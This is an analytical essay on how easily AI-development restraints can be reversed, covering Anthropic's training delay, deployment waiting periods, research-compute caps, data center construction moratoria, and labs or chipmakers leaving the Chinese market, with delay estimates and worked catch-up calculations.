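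It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as it might have done anyway. If so, it would have very little to restore. Another commenter replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. This suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as expensive, but it is poor evidence because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, the same essay set out a program for legislation, and Nolan mentions rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

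A cap on the size of training runs is harder to reverse than a release pause. Labs usually increase run size in stages and learn something from each one. According to AI Impacts, a run using 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the lab had done one a tenth of that size a year earlier. After two years under a cap, a lab may own enough chips for a run 10 or 20 times larger than any it has done, but have no experience with the sizes in between. It can either attempt the large run and risk an expensive failure, or work up to it gradually and take longer.

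Under a cap on research compute, a lab could still do a very large training run if it saved up its allowance. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper for the AI Futures Project. Companies would log what every chip does and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Any work that helps make models more capable would count toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments, data preparation, training and the company's internal use of models for those purposes.

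In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The cap costs the company little because the chips keep earning money. To expand research again when the cap ends, however, the company would have to take chips back from customers who now rely on them, or buy more. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the company could leave those customers alone, put all its new chips into research, and have well over half its compute in research after six months.

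Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Such a waiting period limits neither chips nor training runs. Anthropic will try a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

How much there is to undo depends on how a pause is designed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) favors a design in which the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor and may then use that version only for safety tests until the wait is over. The developer could keep training during the wait, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The post rejects a ban on training the next version, partly because a ban would create an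 algorithmic overhang, a stock of unused improvements that a lab could later apply all at once.

A waiting period is the easiest of these limits to lift. Each wait ends by itself, and if the government abolishes the rule, the lab can switch to its newest model the same day because that model is already trained. The lab can't as easily recover the progress it would have made by using its newest models all along.

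### Why the estimates of delay differ

The AI Futures Project and others have estimated how much later various milestones would arrive under these limits.

| Limit | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
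| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capability compute | The intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculate, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

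A six-week delay sets Anthropic back two or three days because it happens once and affects one run, while researchers keep working on everything else. A two-week wait sets it back a month because it applies to every new model. Each time, the lab does its research with a slightly older model than it could have used, so the next model arrives a little later, and so does the one after that. This also explains why the estimated delay is longer for more distant milestones.

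The delay would be even longer if research stopped during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the lab instead keeps working with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Their result of 126 days, or about four months, falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months, but it doesn't confirm his estimate because a mistake in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which they used, would affect both results. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If companies applied the wait only to big new models, they could still use minor upgrades immediately and the delay would shrink.

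The model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a smaller number. It includes a rule under which a lab does its research with the AI system it had some months earlier. When his equations are solved numerically for a two-month lag, the final milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, arrives about 2.6 months late. The number is probably smaller because better AI systems speed up research only tenfold over Gan's whole scenario, so working with an older one slows research relatively little.

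The same equations give a shorter delay for the compute cap. If a lab cuts capability research from half its compute to 15% and keeps it there, it reaches the final milestone about seven months late. If it starts from the 64% in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the delay is about nine months. Their estimate of a year is rough, and they published the proposal quickly because they thought the situation was urgent.

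Small changes to the assumptions can change the forecast more than the limits do. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether an improvement on a test will be useful in the real world. With no restraint, this moves the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is longer than any in the table. The ranking of the limits is probably more reliable than the number of days given for each, because the ranking follows from whether a limit applies once or repeatedly and how much research it stops.

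Amodei and Lifland judge the six-week delay by different effects. Amodei calls it very substantial compared with the few months that usually separate US frontier companies, and a model that starts training six weeks later may well reach customers six weeks later. Lifland's two or three days is an estimate of how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic could therefore lose a good part of its market lead with almost no change in when those capabilities arrive.

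### How growing compute lets a lab catch up

In the earlier calculation, a lab that started a year late made up more than half of that year because its compute had grown. Gan's equations also give the delay that remains after a stop of any other length.

In his scenario, growth in compute doubles research speed every 12 months. The growth rate *g* is therefore ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 a month. If the research speed that compute provides starts at 1, it is e^(*gt*) at month *t*.

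Better models also speed up research, but this depends on how far the lab has got and not on the date. During a full stop the lab gets no further, so after the restart it faces exactly the same amount of work as before. Without a stop it finishes in month *T*, having done

(e^(*gT*) − 1) / *g*

units of work. If it stops for the first *d* months and finishes in month *T*′, it has done

(e^(*gT*′) − e^(*gd*)) / *g*.

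Both amounts have to be equal, which gives

*T*′ = (1/*g*) × ln(e^(*gd*) + e^(*gT*) − 1).

With *T* = 18 months, e^(*gT*) is 2.83. If the lab stops for 1.5 months, e^(*gd*) is 1.09 and the lab finishes in month 18.5. If it stops for 12 months, e^(*gd*) is 2 and the lab finishes in month 23.2. The residual delays in this table are calculated from the paper's equations and are not estimates of what any real lab would experience.

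| Length of stop | Residual delay at the final milestone | Time made up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 3 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 11.5 months |

By the end of the scenario, the lab has enough compute to do research 2.83 times as fast as its starting compute would allow. At that speed, it needs about 11 days to make up a month of work lost at the start.

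Anthropic's delay is about as long as the stop in the 1.5-month row. In that row, a complete stop leaves half a month of residual delay, or roughly 16 days, while Lifland's estimate for postponing only the pretraining run is two or three days. The two figures come from different models and concern different milestones, but most of the difference presumably comes from the research that Anthropic is continuing.

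In the same calculation, a lab that caps capability research at 15% of its compute for a year, down from 50%, and then returns to 50% reaches the final milestone 2.6 months late. If it kept the cap, it would be over seven months late.

Earlier milestones are delayed more than the last one. After a 12-month stop, the lab reaches the first new level of capability 12 months late. It is 7.4 months late a quarter of the way through the scenario and about 6 months late at the halfway point. A rival can therefore overtake the lab early on, even if the lab would have made up most of the lost time by the end. For this reason, Gan counts a 12-month stop as using up 12 months of the lab's lead.

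A late stop is harder to make up than an early one. If the lab stops for 12 months starting in month 12, it finishes 9.3 months late instead of 5.2, because it loses months when it would have been working faster and has less time left in the scenario to recover.

### What would break the calculation

The lab can make up lost time only if compute grows during the stop. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, and full-speed development still took 18 months, a 12-month stop would leave 7.6 months of delay. With no growth, the full 12 months of delay would remain. A government could prevent that growth by halting data center construction too.

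A pause could also become hard to reverse by accident. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid AI progress comes mostly from rising investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum, which would be difficult to restart. On this view, compute would not accumulate during a pause, because nobody would pay for it.

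This seems more plausible for a long or open-ended pause than for a short one. A six-week pause would hardly affect next year's compute, because companies have already ordered the chips and begun the buildings that will provide it. A pause of several years could well lead investors to cancel projects. Gan's analysis assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule, which he lists as a limitation. ronbodkin's model also uses fixed growth, which ronbodkin considers reasonable for about two years if the market doesn't crash.

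Lost know-how would also slow the recovery. If the lab's research were 10% less productive for the rest of the scenario after a 12-month stop, because some of its people had left and others were out of practice, the residual delay would rise from 5.2 months to 6.1. Gan's equations don't include this productivity loss or the time a lab needs to rehire.

They also include no minimum time for a piece of research. Some steps, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of use, take about as long no matter how many chips a lab has. If such steps made up much of the remaining work, extra compute would save less time.

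AI Impacts describes two extremes for a lab that resumes after a pause. The lab might jump straight to where it would have been, or it might continue at its old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two but doesn't say where. In Gan's scenario, 6.8 of 12 months are recovered. One reason to expect a smaller recovery is the feedback AI Impacts describes, in which better models bring in money, staff and data.

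### Is catching up a benefit or a danger?

Catching up is good for a lab that wants to reverse a restraint. It would also make the lab's threat to resume more credible, which matters for the response window in Gan's work on agreements between countries. People who want the restraint to reduce risk disagree about whether catching up is good. Many of them worry about a compute overhang, in which labs accumulate the means for rapid progress while a rule limits them, then use them all at once when it ends.

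AI Impacts gives two reasons why steady progress over two years would be better than two years without progress followed by a jump to the same level. Time is most useful to safety researchers shortly before dangerous models arrive, because they then have powerful models to study and a better idea of the dangers. Steady progress also gives governments and the public time to adjust.

The same post rejects the broader claim that slowing AI always leads to faster progress later. For example, an overhang can't build up if the measure works by making compute more expensive. An overhang also does no harm while the restraint remains in force and nobody can evade it. The danger is that the restraint ends suddenly, which could happen if a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's advance alarms the government into repealing it.

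Gan shows that catching up can reduce risk. In his model, part of the risk comes from using an AI system of a given capability, and it grows with every month the lab spends at that level. The rest comes from training a stronger system, and depends on how much stronger it is but not on how quickly the lab gets there.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe over the whole scenario from 75% to about 70%. The lab spends the extra year with a fairly weak and safe model, and afterwards moves faster through the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the lab spends the extra year with a model that is already dangerous.

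This result could reverse if rushing is dangerous, for instance because a hurried lab skips tests. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could then add risk.

If safety research works, holding back after the pause lowers the risk by his own estimates. He considers a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research compute to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the lab then returns to its usual research share and catches up, and 15% if it follows its original pace a year late. The comparison isn't exact, since the first pause starts in month 1.5 and the second at month zero, but the direction makes sense because the slower lab has more time for safety research before it reaches the most dangerous models.

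The disagreement depends largely on whether safety researchers can make good use of the extra time. If they can, a regulator has reason to stop labs from catching up, and AI Impacts suggests a training cap that rises gradually instead of ending on a set date. Such a rule would deliberately make the restraint harder for labs to reverse, because each would own chips that it could not yet use for a large training run.

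### Scoring the limits on training

Like the earlier ratings, the ones below are judgments. They assume that a training run is postponed for six weeks, that the other limits last a year, and that compute keeps growing in the meantime. A measure counts as reversed once the lab has a model as capable as the one it would have been using by then without the measure.

| Limit | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third-party dependence | Decay of tacit capacity |
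|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed run | Low to moderate: one training run | Low: the chips and staff are still there | Low if voluntary | Low |
| Ceiling on run size | High: many months, with larger runs in stages | Moderate to high: failed or intermediate runs | Moderate: chip suppliers and new staff | High for very large runs |
| Cap on research compute | Moderate to high: chips move quickly, missed research takes months | Moderate: more chips, or compensation to customers | Moderate: customers hold the capacity | Low to moderate: research continues on a smaller scale |
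| Waiting period | Low for the newest model, moderate for the accumulated delay | Very low | Low | Very low |

The cap on training run size scores worst on loss of know-how because it stops very large runs, which engineers can't fully practice at a smaller scale.

The third-party ratings apply to voluntary limits or laws with a fixed end date, and would be worse under some of the rules now proposed. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on research compute but prefers to block the training of new models until safety measures have improved, and that he suggests Congress let a federal center decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland and his colleagues prefer caps on research compute.

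Under a rule that lasts until safety has improved, a lab that thinks it is ready may have to wait until an official agrees. The same could happen with waiting periods. Amodei would let a government agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially at its discretion, so a lab could plan for the initial wait but not for the extension.

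## How reversible is a halt to data center construction?

Like a release pause or a training cap, a halt to data center construction leaves a lab's existing data centers running. It reduces only future compute, so the shortage begins when the unbuilt data centers would have opened. By then the halt may already be over.

How hard the halt is to undo depends largely on the stage at which it interrupts a project.

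### From land to chips

A developer first secures land and permits and asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator checks whether its power lines can carry the extra load. The developer orders transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment, some of which can take a year or more to arrive. It then constructs the building and finally installs the chips.

The grid connection is often the slowest part. By mid-2026, large users had asked to connect more than 438,000 megawatts in Texas, according to ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the state's grid. That is about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Data centers accounted for nearly 90% of the requested capacity, and many of these projects will never go ahead. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies for earlier ones, so it now studies them in batches. A project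 that filed its documents by July 10, 2026, will learn in spring 2027 how much power it can have. The final plan for upgrading the grid follows in fall 2027, and the upgrades will take longer.

An invented schedule for a large site shows how the stages overlap.

| Stage | Starts in month | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 0 | 12 |
| Grid connection | 3 | 39 |
| Equipment orders | 9 | 27 |
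| Building | 12 | 30 |
| Installing chips | 39 | 42 |

The building is ready in month 30 but has no power until month 39, so construction can run nine months late without delaying the opening. If a government stops building work for six months and lets everything else continue, the site still opens in month 42. A one-year stop delays the opening by three months, and a three-year stop delays it by 27 months.

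Suppose a moratorium lasts only three weeks but stops the paperwork, so the developer misses the deadline for a yearly round of grid applications. Power then arrives in month 51, so the site opens a year late. The three-week moratorium therefore delays the site more than a one-year stop to building.

### A place in the queue

A Texas county nearly caused such a delay. On May 12, 2026, commissioners in Hill County voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers. A developer, RCM Hill, sued, and on June 4 the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The company had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million preparing a 1,235-megawatt project. It argued that the moratorium put its place in ERCOT's first batch at risk, which could delay the project by a year or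 more.

This claim comes from a litigant, but ERCOT's calendar supports it. The county lifted the moratorium five weeks before the July deadline, and applications for the next batch don't open until summer 2027. At this stage the developer had invested little compared with the cost of construction, but it stood to lose a lot of time.

A developer that files on time can still lose its place later. In mid-2027, developers in the first batch have to post financial security and prove that they control their sites. If a halt were in force then, they would have to commit money to land they couldn't yet build on to keep their places. Competition for places is also strong. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reported an estimate that 55 projects would get into the first batch and 62 would probably have to wait.

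The lawsuit over Hill County's moratorium continued after the moratorium was lifted, because RCM Hill wants compensation for harm it says it suffered as soon as the county adopted the measure.

### Halting new sites only

Most US states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause new data centers, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Durham County, North Carolina, approved a nine-month moratorium in August 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*), and WisPolitics reported an 18-month one in Dane County, Wisconsin. These measures mostly respond to worries about water, electricity and land rather than dangerous AI, but they interrupt projects just as a halt meant to restrain AI would.

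New York has the first statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects can still go ahead if the state already considered their applications complete or if they need only local permits.

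The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental review. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline. The old rules may not return when the pause ends. The legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, which could later apply to a project that a developer had shrunk to just under 50 megawatts to avoid the pause. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to the governor in early December.

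Ireland did allow new data centers to connect to the grid again, but with expensive conditions. The energy regulator tightened its criteria for grid connections in November 2021. It said a moratorium was not appropriate, but the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, as William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* explains. Under a new policy from December 2025, large data centers must have enough generation on or near the site to match their entire grid connection, and must match 80% of their yearly electricity use with renewable energy investments in Ireland, according to DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026).

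Developers that already had connection agreements are better placed than newcomers, which have to pay for what is in effect a power plant. Even unused agreements signed before 2021 kept their value through the halt. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* forecasts that developers with existing agreements will provide much of the growth in data center demand over the next decade.

### Singapore and Johor

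Singapore's government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing data center development on State land. It had approved 768 megawatts in five years, up from 307 in the five years before, as Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry reported in *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Developers could still build facilities that the government had already authorized, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*, so the pause blocked new projects but did not interrupt construction already under way.

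Singapore lifted the pause in 2022, then made developers compete for limited capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators after receiving more than 20 proposals, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre-call*. It aimed to allot more within 12 to 18 months, but the second competition opened only in December 2025. AsiaOne's *4 data centre operators chosen to expand at Jurong Island* (2026) reports that four operators provisionally received 50 megawatts each in August 2026.

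The two competitions awarded 280 megawatts in about four years, or 70 a year, compared with an earlier rate of about 154 a year. Some of the slowdown was deliberate, since Singapore wanted fewer and more efficient data centers. But even after the pause ended, developers could not build as before, because they had to compete for capacity.

Meanwhile, developers were building in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor's operating capacity grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026, with another 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). That nearly matches the property consultancy Knight Frank's count of 1,118 megawatts in operation in Singapore, reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Singapore's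 government gives a higher total of more than 1,400 megawatts, but Johor is growing much faster by either count.

*Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, calls Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium and puts its gain at US$35 billion. The pause probably doesn't explain all of that gain. More than 90% of Johor's current capacity opened after 2023, when Singapore was already accepting projects again and demand for AI was rising everywhere. Johor also has land and power that Singapore lacks. Still, the pause gave developers a reason to find sites and partners in Johor, and later projects could build on those.

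Singapore kept its existing data centers and could approve new ones again, but it did not regain its position as the region's fastest-growing hub. Companies lost much less than the country did. Microsoft, for example, invested in Johor and won a share of Singapore's first competition. Data centers for training AI models would probably move even more easily, because they don't need to be near their users.

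Investment may move again now that Malaysia is tightening its own rules. One property analyst told Reuters he was seeing more inquiries about Thailand.

### Stopping half-built sites

These moratoria mostly spared projects already under construction, so they give little evidence about abandoned building sites. Nuclear power offers a much longer case. In 2013, two utilities began building a pair of reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. They abandoned the project in 2017 after delays, cost overruns and fraud, having spent $9 billion, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026).

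Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* (2025) reports that the board of the state-owned utility Santee Cooper approved a proposal from the investment firm Brookfield in October 2025 to finish the reactors. The approval didn't restart construction, but in February 2026 workers began cleaning the site, installing lights, checking the inventory and scanning old records, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026). Brookfield has requested a grid connection for 2031.

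Brookfield expects to decide in the first quarter of 2028 whether to commit its money, and Santee Cooper says construction could begin then. That would be more than ten years after the utilities stopped building and 29 months after the board's vote. The first cost estimate isn't due until the end of 2027. Brookfield must also find a company to operate the reactors and get new federal licenses, because the owners gave up the original ones in 2019.

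If the sale goes through, Santee Cooper will receive $2.7 billion and keep up to a quarter of the project. This values what remains at between $2.7 billion and $3.6 billion, or 30% to 40% of the $9 billion originally spent. That percentage is only a rough guide to how much value was lost by stopping construction, because overruns had inflated the original spending and the sale price also depends on current demand for nuclear power.

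Accounts of the site's condition differ. Santee Cooper says its decision to maintain the equipment will make completion quicker and cheaper, but it is selling and so has an interest in a favorable account. Nuclear Engineering International's *VC Summer project restart challenged* describes reactor vessels and steam generators degrading outdoors for more than eight years. Santee Cooper had sold more than $100 million of equipment, including reactor coolant pumps, although 80% to 90% of the hard parts were still in stock, according to S&P Global (2025).

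Some of the know-how for building the VC Summer reactors improved while the site was idle. The design was new when construction began, and the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *VC Summer Resolution* (2024) notes that its drawings are now complete, which should speed up the work. Builders in Georgia had also finished two reactors of the same type in the meantime. A state that halts data center construction alone could likewise learn from construction elsewhere, but it couldn't do so if the halt were worldwide.

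As at V.C. Summer, a halted data center project can lose its permits, contracts and teams while most of the hardware is still there. The ten-year gap there is not a forecast for data centers, though, because the utilities abandoned that project with no plan to return, and a data center needs no nuclear license.

### Chips that wait

A reactor of this type has a design life of 60 years, so an unused part can be stored for ten years and still have a full working life ahead, provided it hasn't corroded. AI chips become outdated much faster. Suppose a lab has bought $10 billion of chips for a half-built site, has nowhere else to put them, and their market value falls by 30% a year. The chips would lose about $400 million of their value in six weeks, $3 billion in a year and $6.6 billion in three years. The 30% is an assumption, and old chips would hold their value better during a shortage.

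The chips still run as fast as they did when new, so a lab that only wants the computing power it originally planned can install them after the halt. If it wants to match rivals that have newer chips, it has to buy new ones and may also need to change the building's power supply and cooling.

A lab that hasn't bought its chips yet avoids this loss. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, the same $10 billion buys about 43% more computing after a one-year halt. The lab still loses a year's use of the site, but the site opens with better chips. A halt is therefore much cheaper just before a lab orders its chips than just after they arrive. In a short halt, a lab that already has its chips might rent space for them in a finished data center.

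### Scoring the halt

The ratings below are judgments about a nationwide halt with a fixed end date, assuming that developers of half-built sites have already ordered their chips. A halt counts as reversed once as much construction is under way as before, with permits, places in the grid connection queue, suppliers and crews restored. The compute that would have come online in the meantime doesn't have to be recovered.

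| Halt | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third-party dependence | Decay of tacit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sites, six weeks | Low, but a year if developers miss a grid deadline | Very low | Low to moderate | Very low |
| New sites, one year | Moderate | Low to moderate | High: grid operators and permit offices | Low |
| New sites, three years | High | Moderate to high: new conditions | High | Moderate |
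| Half-built sites, six weeks | Low: days or weeks | Low: idle crews and equipment | Low | Very low |
| Half-built sites, one year | Moderate: months | High: repairs, rehiring and aging chips | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Half-built sites, three years | High: a year or more | Very high | High: lapsed permits and lost grid places | Moderate to high |

A six-week halt is short compared with the delays common in data center construction. The consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, for reasons including grid connections, equipment and local opposition, according to AsiaOne. Most developers could probably absorb a six-week halt if no deadline fell within it.

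A halt is fairly reversible in terms of know-how because electricians and builders can keep most of their skills in practice by building factories or hospitals. Over three years, though, the teams that specialize in fitting out and testing large data centers would probably break up. Teams from half-built sites would also take with them their knowledge of which parts were actually finished.

A developer can repair most of the physical damage by spending money. It can pay guards and maintenance staff during the halt, then outbid others for crews and replace outdated chips. It can sometimes buy an earlier delivery slot from a supplier or another customer. As with the drillships, upkeep is worth the cost only if a restart is likely enough.

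A lost place in the grid queue is harder to recover, though developers can sometimes shorten the wait. ERCOT offers faster connections to customers who build their own generation or let it cut their power when the local grid is under strain. A rich developer could also buy a site that already has a connection agreement, but this adds no grid capacity, so it can't work for everyone trying to restart at once.

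A government that wants its halt to be easy to undo could forbid building but let grid studies, permit applications and equipment orders continue. New York's order does nearly the opposite, holding up incomplete applications while letting projects with completed applications go ahead. That lets builders finish half-built sites, but it could also make the shortage of new data centers last well beyond the moratorium.

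## How reversible is leaving a market?

A lab that stops selling in one country keeps its models, chips and researchers, and can still sell everywhere else. Most of what it gives up depends on other people: customers' habits, a regulator's license, local staff, and a market position that rivals can take more easily once it leaves. The lab can't save any of these for later, as it can a half-trained model.

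### Four ways to leave

A company can withdraw from a country in four ways, which usually give up more the further down the table they stand.

| Step | What the lab loses | What it needs in order to return |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new customers | Growth in that country | Reopened sign-ups |
| Cutting off existing customers | Current revenue, and the software customers built around its models | Customers who are willing to come back |
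| Closing local operations | Local staff, offices and often licenses | New hires and a regulator's consent |
| Selling local operations | All of these, to a buyer who may become a competitor | The buyer's consent as well |

The software that customers build around a model is called an integration. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, writes instructions, tests and safety checks to suit that model. If the lab stops serving the insurer, its engineers have to redo this work for a competitor's model. Switching again would take more work, so the insurer is then less likely to leave the competitor.

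A lab's presence in a market also keeps rivals out, because a newcomer has to persuade customers to drop a product that works. Once the lab has left, a newcomer only has to offer an adequate product. If the newcomer signs the lab's former customers to two-year contracts, the lab has to wait for those contracts to run out whether it returns after six months or 18, so returning early gains it little.

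### OpenAI and Anthropic in China

In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau less than two weeks' notice that it would cut off their access to its API (Dou, 2024, *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*). An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a lab's models. China had long blocked ChatGPT, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes the API as a back door, so OpenAI had little official standing in the market to lose.

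Chinese companies immediately tried to win over OpenAI's users with free tokens, the word fragments by which labs measure and charge for use. TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) reports that Alibaba offered 22 million, Zhipu offered 150 million, and Baidu matched each customer's OpenAI usage. Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that Tencent offered new users 100 million. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, Zhipu's offer was worth $150. The companies evidently expected to win these customers cheaply, though customers who are about to lose their service have limited bargaining power.

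OpenAI's models remained partly available in the region. Microsoft said customers in Hong Kong could still reach them through its cloud service, and it directed those in mainland China to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner 21Vianet, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Customers who used these services might have kept much of their integration work.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, including China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore lost access too. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue.

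Both labs chose to leave and could return by changing their terms of service. The two cases show how fast rivals move in, but not how many customers a returning lab would recover, because neither lab has gone back.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, tried to return to the Chinese market after the US government forced it out. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter before the rule, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus chips and purchase commitments.

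The two sales figures add up to $7.1 billion, a rough baseline for one quarter. It may be too high, because buyers who expected tighter rules had reason to stock up.

Washington then relaxed the restriction twice. In August 2025 it licensed some H20 sales, which brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that November that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). In December, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers. The first license followed in February 2026, and the chips were subject to a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States for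 inspection.

| Period | Licensed sales to China | Share of the $7.1 billion baseline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | About $60 million in all | Under 1% |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 13% |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 34% |
| From November 2026 | None planned | 0% |

The July figure comes from *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), which reports that the first H200s made up less than 1% of $89 billion in data center revenue. The October figure and the report of the halt come from *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

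Sales recovered to a peak of about a third of their old level 18 months after the restriction began, and then stopped. Over the six quarters after April 2025, they totalled at most about 8% of what six baseline quarters would have brought. Nvidia had also grown, so the best quarter's $2.4 billion was only 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that it reported for the quarter to October 2026. The baseline $7.1 billion would have been about 15% of its revenue in early 2025.

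The US government had consented by then, but the Chinese government mostly had not. China's planning agency had to approve each purchase individually, and officials wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

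Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers those cards, it could earn more from China than it did before, though from a different product. The US or Chinese government could still block the orders.

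It isn't clear whether Nvidia or Beijing ended the H200 sales. Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice, but also reports that Beijing was already refusing most deliveries. Hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more.

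A supplier can also lose a territory but keep many of its customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, which counts revenue by where customers have their headquarters, shows that sales to companies from mainland China and Hong Kong fell only from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026. Some of that revenue presumably came from data centers that Chinese companies use abroad. According to Technopolis News, US rules issued on November 16, 2026 now restrict such sales too, by barring advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely.

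Nvidia was forced out and wanted to return, so lack of interest can't explain the weak recovery. A company that chose to leave may stay away because it prefers to. But Beijing was responding to years of American export controls, and it might treat a lab that had left for safety reasons more kindly. Even so, a government that worries about depending on foreign technology may care more about the interruption than the reason for it.

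### Google's search service

Google's withdrawal from China is a much older case. In January 2010, after a cyberattack that it traced to China, the company announced it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. In March it began redirecting mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Google chose to leave, although the Chinese government had made staying unattractive.

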